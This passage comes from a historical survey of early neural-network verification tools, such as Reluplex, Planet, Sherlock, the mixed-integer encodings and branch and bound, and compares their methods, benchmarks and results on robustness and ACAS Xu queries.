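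The probabilities come from a softmax layer, which contains exponentials. If zₘ and zⱼ are the scores before that layer, the ratio of the two probabilities is e^(zₘ − zⱼ), so the condition becomes linear:

zₘ ≥ zⱼ + ln α

The program needs two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the altered input. The largest networks for which Cheng and colleagues report Φₘ had 70 hidden neurons and chose manoeuvres in a highway simulation. Computing Φₘ for one of them took 2,247 seconds with 360 parallel threads. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that they sometimes had to set α high to get an answer. In one case they set it to 78, which excludes every input about which the network is less certain than that.

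Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, took the bound calculation further. They went through the network layer by layer and, for each neuron, solved two mixed-integer programs that covered all the layers before it. Each new bound made the later programs easier. A solver maximising a value has a proved upper limit at every stage, so Fischetti and Jo could stop after five minutes and use the limit reached by then. Such bounds are therefore correct even if the solver does not finish, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues had written.

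They tested this on small MNIST networks by looking for the smallest total pixel change that would make the network classify a digit as a chosen wrong one, with the wrong digit's score at least 20% above all the others. They did 100 runs per network, each limited to 300 seconds. The basic version used bounds that CPLEX calculated itself.

| Hidden ReLUs | Solved, basic (%) | Solved, tightened (%) | Average time, basic (s) | Average time, tightened (s) |
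|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 in 3 layers | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 48 in 6 layers | 97 | 100 | 48.2 | 7.5 |
| 46 in 4 layers | 64 | 100 | 158.5 | 12.1 |
| 54 in 5 layers | 24 | 98 | 263.0 | 43.9 |
| 70 in 5 layers | 7 | 67 | 290.9 | 171.1 |

The solver, networks and queries were the same in both versions, so the bounds must have caused the improvement. The times don't include calculating the bounds, but these bounds hold for every possible image, so they can be calculated once and reused for all later queries about the same network.

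### Searching first and proving afterwards

In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) kept a simple big-M encoding and reduced the solver's work. Their tool, Sherlock, calculates a network's highest and lowest outputs over a set of inputs, to within 0.001.

Suppose the output has two peaks, of height 2 and 3. Sherlock starts at a random input and climbs, say, to the peak at 2. It then uses Gurobi to search for an input with an output of at least 2.001. Gurobi finds one with an output of 2.4, and Sherlock climbs from there to 3. Gurobi then proves that no input reaches 3.001, so 3.001 is an upper limit, and the true maximum is at most 0.001 below it.

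Each step of Sherlock's local search solves a linear program within the current linear region, much like the method of Bastani and colleagues, but Sherlock's final check covers all the regions. That check is still a full mixed-integer problem, so the local search saves time only before the check begins.

Sherlock found the output range of a controller with three inputs and 500 ReLUs. It also proved that an MNIST network with 350 ReLUs would still label one image as 5 under a chosen set of changes to a block of 5 × 10 pixels. The score for 5 never fell below 9.62, and no other score rose above 5.71. Sherlock took just under ten minutes on the largest network, which had 1,500 ReLUs but only two inputs.

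Dutta and colleagues also ran Sherlock and Reluplex on 1,400 randomly generated networks, with a limit of 20 minutes each. Sherlock finished 953 and Reluplex finished 337, including ten that Sherlock did not. Because Reluplex returns only yes or no, the researchers ran it repeatedly on ever smaller intervals, with a looser tolerance of 0.01.

These counts are a poor measure of speed because many Reluplex runs ended with an error message before the time limit. On 100 very sparse networks of 80 ReLUs, for example, Reluplex finished only three, each in less than two seconds. The other 97 failures are more plausibly due to faults in the prototype than to a slow search.

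### Settling phases before the search begins

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) combined tight bounds with a rule for deciding how much computation to use on each bound. The first version, posted by Tjeng and Tedrake in November 2017, used interval arithmetic followed by small mixed-integer programs. A revision with Xiao introduced the linear programs described here.

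The tool limits the inputs to a box around one image, cut off where a pixel would become darker than black or brighter than white. It then processes the ReLUs layer by layer. For a ReLU with input z and output a, it takes these steps:

1. It calculates a lower bound l and an upper bound u for z by interval arithmetic.
2. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always active, and the tool writes a = z. If u is at most 0, the ReLU is always inactive, and the tool writes a = 0. Neither case needs a switch or any further work on the bounds.
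3. If the phase is still open, the tool minimises and maximises z with linear programs that cover all the earlier layers in relaxed form. It then repeats the test in step 2.
4. If the phase remains open, the tool adds a switch δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

The two bounds replace the single constant M. If z lies between −0.1 and 10, M would have to be at least 10 in both places, but with separate bounds the last constraint uses only 0.1.

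The first layer doesn't require linear programs because the pixels vary independently, which makes interval arithmetic exact there. In the last layer, the tool drops any label whose highest possible score is below another label's lowest possible score.

A network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and six ReLUs shows how the program shrinks. The inputs to the ReLUs are:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = −x₁ − x₂, z₃ = x₁ + 3, z₄ = x₂ − 2

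z₅ = a₁ + a₂ − 3, z₆ = a₁ − a₂ + a₃ + a₄ − 3

Interval arithmetic shows that z₃ is at least 2 and z₄ at most −1, so the third ReLU is always active and the fourth always inactive. The first two can each be in either phase, with inputs between −2 and 2. In the second layer, interval arithmetic allows a₁ and a₂ to both be 2, so it only bounds z₅ between −3 and 1. A linear program shows that a₁ + a₂ is at most 2, so z₅ is at most −1 and the fifth ReLU is always inactive. The sixth can be in either phase, since the true range of z₆ is −3 to 3.

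| | Switches | Continuous variables | Phase combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain encoding | 6 | 8 | 64 |
| After interval arithmetic | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| After linear programs | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The continuous variables are the two inputs and the ReLU outputs that the program still has to calculate. The tool solves at most four linear programs here, compared with 12 if it used them for every neuron.

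The reduction was much larger on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, an average of only 121 ReLUs per image could still be either active or inactive. Gurobi reached an answer for more than 95% of the images without branching on any binary variable.

Tjeng and colleagues checked all 10,000 test images for this network in about ten hours. They proved that 95.62% would keep the correct label and found a misclassified input within the box for each of the other 4.38%. Earlier work had only shown that the share of vulnerable images was between 4.11%, the lower bound from a strong attack, and 5.82%, the upper bound from the best earlier proof method.

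They also removed one feature at a time to measure its effect on this network. The table gives average times per image in seconds.

| Version | Calculating bounds | Solving | Timed out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 3.44 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Linear programs without the interval stage | 7.66 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Bounds for all possible images, not just the box | 1.49 | 56.47 | 0.47 |
| One M per ReLU, the larger of −l and u | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 3 |

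The third row excludes about an hour spent on bounds that could be reused for every image, and the last row covers only 100 images. The version in the last row used looser constants and also restored the switches for ReLUs whose phase was known, so the row does not show how much each change contributed to the slowdown.

### The comparison with Reluplex

Tjeng and colleagues reported that their tool was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to an MNIST image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They measured the size of a change by the most altered pixel. They took Reluplex's times from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) rather than running it themselves.

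Tjeng and colleagues tested the same property with the same network weights, images and target labels as that paper, and used a single thread. The hardware was not matched, since they ran their own tool on a virtual machine with 2.2 GHz processors. The networks were very small, with two or three layers of 20 ReLUs, and none came from ACAS Xu.

Two other differences favoured the mixed-integer tool. It minimises the change directly, whereas Reluplex needs a series of yes-or-no queries to find a minimum. It also used Gurobi, while Reluplex was built on the free package GLPK. When Tjeng and colleagues ran their own tool with GLPK on the convolutional network, the average time rose from 3.5 to 35.8 seconds, and almost 4% of the images timed out. The choice of solver might therefore explain a factor of ten, and the repeated queries a further factor of several. The mixed-integer tool was clearly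 faster at this task, but the comparison does not show how much of the speedup came from its encoding.

The first version made a weaker comparison, because its Reluplex times came from a personal communication and were for a network with the same architecture but on different hardware. It compared against *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), which uses Reluplex to search for the closest adversarial example, starting from one found by an attack. That study covered ten MNIST images with nine wrong labels each, and Reluplex timed out on some of them.

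### How much the encoding explains

Katz and colleagues had given Gurobi a very large M in the trial where it failed on five of eight queries. The 2017 results suggest that this encoding largely caused the failure. The best evidence comes from Fischetti and Jo's two versions and Tjeng and colleagues' removal tests, because both kept the same solver and changed only its input. Bunel and colleagues saw tighter bounds have the same effect on ACAS Xu networks. But none of the five groups repeated the original eight queries. Lomuscio and Maganti noted that the data for the Reluplex experiments were not public, as did Dutta and colleagues.

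Better encodings did not remove the difficulty altogether. Even with their improvements, the solvers ran out of time or became very slow on these problems:

| Source | Network | Allowed inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 4 layers of 50 ReLUs, MNIST | change of up to 0.05 | 2 of 5 queries unsolved after an hour |
| Dutta and colleagues | 5 layers of 50 ReLUs, half the weights non-zero | 10 inputs from −1 to 1 | none of 100 networks solved in 20 minutes |
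| Fischetti and Jo | 6 layers with 186 ReLUs, MNIST | any image | an hour or more |
| Tjeng and colleagues | 1 layer of 500 ReLUs, MNIST | 0.1 per pixel | 16.45% of images unsolved after 20 minutes |
| Tjeng and colleagues | convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs, MNIST | 0.1 per pixel | 3% of images unsolved after 20 minutes |

(Cheng and colleagues define the size of a change as the sum over all pixels. A label that flips at a total of 0.05 would be extraordinarily fragile, so their figure may be a limit for each pixel.)

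The last network in the table has the same architecture as the one for which Tjeng and colleagues settled every image, but different training. On average, 546 of its ReLUs remained open, compared with 121 in the other network, and the average time was 136 seconds, compared with 3.5. In the network with a single layer, 298 of 500 ReLUs remained open. The number of open ReLUs was a better guide to difficulty than the total number of ReLUs.

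This also qualifies the largest results. In the later version of the paper, verifying a network for CIFAR-10 photographs with 107,496 ReLUs took an average of 15 seconds per image, but only about 1,900 of those ReLUs were open. This network and the other large ones had been trained to be robust to small changes in the input. In networks without such training, Tjeng and colleagues could settle very few ReLUs in advance.

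They also found that changing the network could help as much as changing the mixed-integer program. In the single-layer network, they set to zero the smallest 80% of the weights into the hidden layer and the smallest 25% of the weights out of it. The share of images for which verification timed out fell from 16.45% to 3.23%, while the ordinary test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

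## How the early verifiers compare, and how they became one research area

The table compares the methods from NeVer to the mixed-integer tools. The last column gives the conditions on the soundness and completeness entries.

| Case | Activation | Property | Solver | Largest network | Sound | Complete | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeVer, 2010 | sigmoid | output stays within a range | HySAT | 3 hidden neurons | yes | no | sure to settle a true rule only if it holds with a margin |
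| Scheibler and colleagues, 2015 | sigmoid | cart avoids forbidden states | iSAT3 | 2 hidden layers | yes | no | proofs cover the simulated cart |
| Bastani and colleagues, 2016 | ReLU, max-pooling | distance to nearest adversarial example | linear programming | 23 layers | no | no | exact inside one linear region, for one wrong label |
| DLV, 2016 | ReLU, sigmoid | same label throughout a region | Z3 | 138 million parameters, 20,000 neurons varied | only with minimal steps | yes, the search is finite | minimal steps are impractical to compute |
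| Reluplex, 2017 | ReLU | linear conditions | modified GLPK | 300 ReLUs | yes | yes | exact arithmetic |
| Planet, 2017 | ReLU, max-pooling | linear conditions | MiniSat, GLPK | 66 neurons with phases | yes | yes | exact arithmetic |
| Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017 | ReLU | linear conditions | Gurobi | 512 hidden ReLUs | yes | yes | exact arithmetic, M large enough |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2017 | ReLU, inverse tangent | local robustness, maximum resilience | CPLEX | 300 hidden neurons | yes | for ReLU only | exact arithmetic |
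| Sherlock, 2017 | ReLU | output range | Gurobi | 1,500 ReLUs | yes | to within 0.001 | exact arithmetic |
| Fischetti and Jo, 2017 | ReLU | smallest change that gives a chosen wrong label | CPLEX | 186 ReLUs | yes | yes | exact arithmetic |
| Tjeng and colleagues, 2017 | ReLU, max-pooling | local robustness, smallest adversarial change | Gurobi | 107,496 ReLUs, in a later revision | yes | yes | exact arithmetic |

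Setting aside floating-point rounding errors, the seven tools from 2017 are the first in the table to be both sound and complete without relying on a condition that users cannot check in practice. Network size is a poor measure of progress, because DLV varied only a small part of its largest network and Sherlock's largest network had only two inputs.

Nearly all the methods negate the rule and search for an input that breaks it. Some return a yes or no, while others calculate the smallest harmful change or the highest output, but one kind of answer can often replace the other. For example, if the smallest change that alters a label is 0.03, the network is robust to changes of 0.02.

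The methods differ mainly in what they divide into cases. NeVer and iSAT3 divide the ranges of the neurons' values, DLV divides a region into steps, and the ReLU methods divide the problem by phase. Bastani and colleagues examined only one combination of phases, while the 2017 tools examine as many as are needed for a proof.

Years later, researchers still disagreed about how to classify some of these methods. In 2020, Bunel and colleagues listed DLV among unsound methods, by which they meant methods that can only disprove false properties. Tjeng and colleagues called it incomplete, their term for verifiers that reason about an outer approximation of the network's behaviour. DLV checks a finite set of points and can miss behaviour between them, so "unsound" fits better. Tjeng and colleagues also counted the 2015 cart-pole study among complete methods, although iSAT3 can stop at a small box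 without deciding whether it contains a solution.

### Fifteen months of preprints

In September 2016, Lindsey Kuper searched for recent work on verifying neural networks. A 2003 survey had concluded that such networks did not fit the existing ways of developing and certifying software, and Kuper wondered whether this was still true. According to *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, the first relevant paper Kuper found in the software-verification literature was the one on NeVer, then six years old. The search missed the cart-pole study and the preprint by Bastani and colleagues. This was only one person's search, but it suggests that the existing work was hard to find.

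The situation changed quickly from the following month:

| Month | Preprints and conference papers |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | DLV preprint |
| December 2016 | Bastani and colleagues at NIPS, a machine-learning conference |
| February 2017 | Reluplex preprint |
| May 2017 | preprints by Cheng and colleagues and Ehlers |
| June 2017 | preprint by Lomuscio and Maganti |
| July 2017 | DLV and Reluplex at Computer Aided Verification (CAV) |
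| September 2017 | Sherlock preprint |
| October 2017 | Cheng and colleagues and Ehlers at Automated Technology for Verification and Analysis (ATVA) |
| November 2017 | preprints by Bunel and colleagues and by Tjeng and Tedrake |
| December 2017 | preprint by Fischetti and Jo |

In September and October 2017, two groups started another line of work by using SAT solvers to verify binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values.

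The related-work sections show how much the groups knew of each other's work. The first DLV preprint appeared before Reluplex and so doesn't discuss it, but by the time of CAV, Huang and colleagues and Katz and colleagues were criticising each other's methods. Ehlers and Cheng's group both knew of NeVer, the cart-pole study, DLV, Reluplex and the work of Bastani and colleagues. Neither mentioned the other's work, although their preprints appeared in the same month and they later published at the same conference.

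Lomuscio and Maganti covered related work less completely, citing Bastani and colleagues, DLV and Reluplex but not NeVer, Planet or Cheng and colleagues. They described Reluplex as independent work with largely the same aims, but later in the paper they wrote that no other approach to reachability existed to compare their results with.

All six of these groups, including Bunel and colleagues, cited Bastani and colleagues, whose method could not prove robustness. Work from before 2010 remained almost unknown. Bunel and colleagues named Zakrzewski as the first to propose a verification method for simple networks, but none of the six groups mentioned Thrun.

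### Shared code and shared queries

By the time of the CAV conference, anyone could download Reluplex and DLV. Ehlers released Planet as open-source software, with the scripts for training his networks and translating them into input files. The mixed-integer tools were harder to obtain. Lomuscio and Maganti referred readers to supplementary material for their code, but Tjeng and colleagues later wrote that none of the four earlier mixed-integer verifiers had publicly available code.

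Kuper was among the first people outside Stanford to use Reluplex. By May 2017, Kuper's group at Intel Labs was sponsoring and working with the Stanford team, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged Kuper's comments and a grant from Intel. Kuper reran some of the robustness experiments with similar results, tried a few new inputs, and asked readers to suggest other networks to verify, especially from safety-critical systems.

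Such networks were scarce, which helps explain why those from ACAS Xu became a standard test. They came from a real application, had rules that engineers cared about, and were small enough to verify but too large for general-purpose solvers. The Stanford data were not yet public when Lomuscio and Maganti wrote in June 2017, but Bunel and colleagues used the released networks a few months later.

Ehlers compared Planet with Yices and Gurobi because those two solvers had done best in the Stanford trial of Reluplex. The tools still had no common input format, so Bunel and colleagues had to write software to translate queries between Reluplex and Planet.

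### One framework for Reluplex and Planet

Bunel and colleagues first put every query into the same form by adding layers that give the network a single output, which is positive for every allowed input exactly when the rule holds. The verifier then only has to check whether the lowest possible output is above zero.

For the digit classifier that should always answer "7" on some set of images, the added output is the smallest of nine differences, each the score for 7 minus the score for another digit. A max-pooling neuron can calculate this, because the smallest of several numbers is minus the largest of their negatives. One query then replaces the nine described earlier.

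In this form, verification is a minimisation problem, which a verifier can solve by branch and bound, as mixed-integer solvers do. The verifier has to choose which subproblem to examine next, how to split it and how to calculate the bounds. Reluplex and Planet both split on ReLU phases and examined subproblems in no particular order.

Bunel and colleagues then changed these choices one at a time. Their basic method, BaB, splits the box of allowed inputs in half along its longest side. It rebuilds Planet's triangles for each half, so the bounds tighten as the boxes shrink. It always continues with the subproblem with the lowest bound. A variant, reluBaB, splits on phases instead.

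Another variant, BaBSB, estimates the effect of splitting each side of the box before choosing one. For each side, it calculates quick, rough bounds for the two halves, using a method that Zico Kolter and Eric Wong had designed for training robust networks, and then makes the split that raises the lower bound most. If the output depends mainly on one of the shorter sides, BaB may split longer sides several times before reaching it, while BaBSB can split it at once.

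### The results of the comparison

Bunel and colleagues used three sets of queries: Ehlers's 500 about vehicle collisions, 188 about ACAS Xu, and a new set called PCAMNIST. Each method ran on one processor core with 20 GB of memory and a limit of two hours per query. They did not count a query as solved if the tool returned a counterexample that did not break the rule. The results below come from a revised version of the November 2017 preprint.

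Most methods solved all the collision queries in about ten seconds, so these queries did little to distinguish the tools. The ACAS Xu queries were much harder. Reluplex, the best of the existing methods, solved 149 queries (79.26%) within two hours. BaBSB solved 185 (98.40%) within one hour and reached Reluplex's total in about a hundredth of the time.

The methods made very different trade-offs between speed and the number of subproblems. The table gives the average time for one subproblem.

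| Method | Splits on | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| BaB | inputs | 2.11 |
| BaBSB | inputs | 1.81 |
| reluBaB | phases | 1.69 |
| Reluplex | phases | 0.30 |
| Gurobi with Planet's bounds | phases | 0.017 |
| Planet | phases | 0.0015 |

Planet could examine about 1,200 subproblems in the time BaBSB took for one. But on 20 of the ACAS Xu queries, the new methods needed far fewer subproblems than Planet, and BaBSB needed about a tenth as many as BaB.

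These subproblem counts are better evidence for the new methods than the running times. Bunel and colleagues solved their linear programs with Gurobi, while Reluplex and Planet used the slower GLPK, so part of the difference in time may come from the solver. The counts depend much less on solver speed.

The variants also help explain the improvement. BaB and reluBaB performed similarly on ACAS Xu, so splitting on inputs instead of phases made little difference by itself. But reluBaB did much better than Planet, which also splits on phases and uses the same triangles but does not rebuild them after each split. The tighter bounds from rebuilding were therefore worth the extra computation on these networks.

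Input splitting succeeded on the ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs. Halving the range of every input once gives 32 boxes for these networks, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels. In 2020, Bunel and colleagues added a rule for choosing which ReLU to split on in convolutional networks. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) cites their work as showing that splitting on ReLUs is far more efficient than splitting inputs when a network has many inputs.

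Bunel and colleagues designed PCAMNIST to show what makes a query hard. They started with a network with ten inputs and four layers of 25 neurons, then varied one feature at a time. Queries took longer when the network had more inputs or wider layers. They also took longer when the rule held or failed only narrowly, as they had with NeVer in 2010.

The trends were similar for all the methods, and Bunel and colleagues took this as a sign that some properties are inherently hard to verify, not just hard for a particular solver. This is plausible, but the methods all split the query into cases and use linear relaxations, so other queries might be hard for a very different method.

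Bunel and colleagues called their study the first experimental comparison of existing verification methods. Katz and colleagues had already compared their own tool with general-purpose solvers, as had Ehlers, and Dutta and colleagues compared Sherlock with Reluplex. The study by Bunel and colleagues was broader because it ran several specialised methods on queries from different groups. The winning method was their own, however, so the comparison was not neutral. They also left out DLV, NeVer and the method of Bastani and colleagues because these did not meet their standard for a formal guarantee on the whole query. Tjeng and colleagues later recommended the study as a good overview of the field.

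### Why 2016 and 2017?

The spread of ReLUs best explains why exact verification began to work on larger networks. Lomuscio and Maganti wrote that ReLUs had replaced the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent over the previous few years because they made training converge better. All seven tools from 2017 make use of the fact that ReLUs are piecewise linear. In the 2023 tests on small networks, which come close to a controlled comparison, the solver cvc5 settled most of the queries about ReLUs but none about the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent.

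ReLUs explain the timing less well. A paper by Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton that helped make them popular appeared in 2010, the same year as NeVer, so researchers could have built something like Planet several years before 2017.

Adversarial examples gave researchers a property to check on image classifiers, and most of the robustness work in the table depends on them. But they had been known since 2013, and they don't explain all of the early work. Katz and colleagues mentioned them as a motive but took their ten main properties from collision avoidance, and the cart-pole studies also concerned control.

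Interest in autonomous vehicles and aircraft fits the dates better. The papers led by Katz, Huang and Cheng all cite a 2016 paper by Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues on steering a car with a neural network. Introductions are weak evidence of motive, because researchers use them to make their work sound important. Funding and access to networks are stronger evidence. A British research grant on mobile autonomy supported DLV, and Intel supported Reluplex. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, two of Reluplex's developers, had also co-written a 2016 paper on replacing the ACAS Xu lookup table with neural networks, so the Stanford team had a suitable case study just before Reluplex appeared.

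The explanation with the least support is that general-purpose solvers had improved. These solvers still failed on most of the Stanford queries in 2017, and Kuper blamed slow progress partly on researchers who used SMT solvers as black boxes. Reluplex and Planet also relied on older ideas. Reluplex used a technique from 2006 to hand its case splits to the search engine, and Planet used a method from 1991 to shorten clauses.

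Commercial solvers did matter for the mixed-integer tools. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced Gurobi with GLPK, their verifier became ten times slower. But nobody appears to have run a solver from 2010 on the improved encodings of 2017, so it is impossible to say how much the solvers' own progress contributed.

### What later verifiers kept

By 2025, most leading verifiers used branch and bound with linear relaxations, and researchers were still improving the choices that Bunel and colleagues had identified. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* addresses the order of the subproblems, and *Clip-and-Verify* tightens bounds with less computation. Clause learning, which Planet had used, returned in PICID and in NeuralSAT, a strong competitor in the annual competition. In 2026, Elsaleh and colleagues extended it across related queries.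 Researchers also still used the ACAS Xu networks to test new tools, including PICID in 2025. None of these tools relies on NeVer's fixed boxes or DLV's grid of points.
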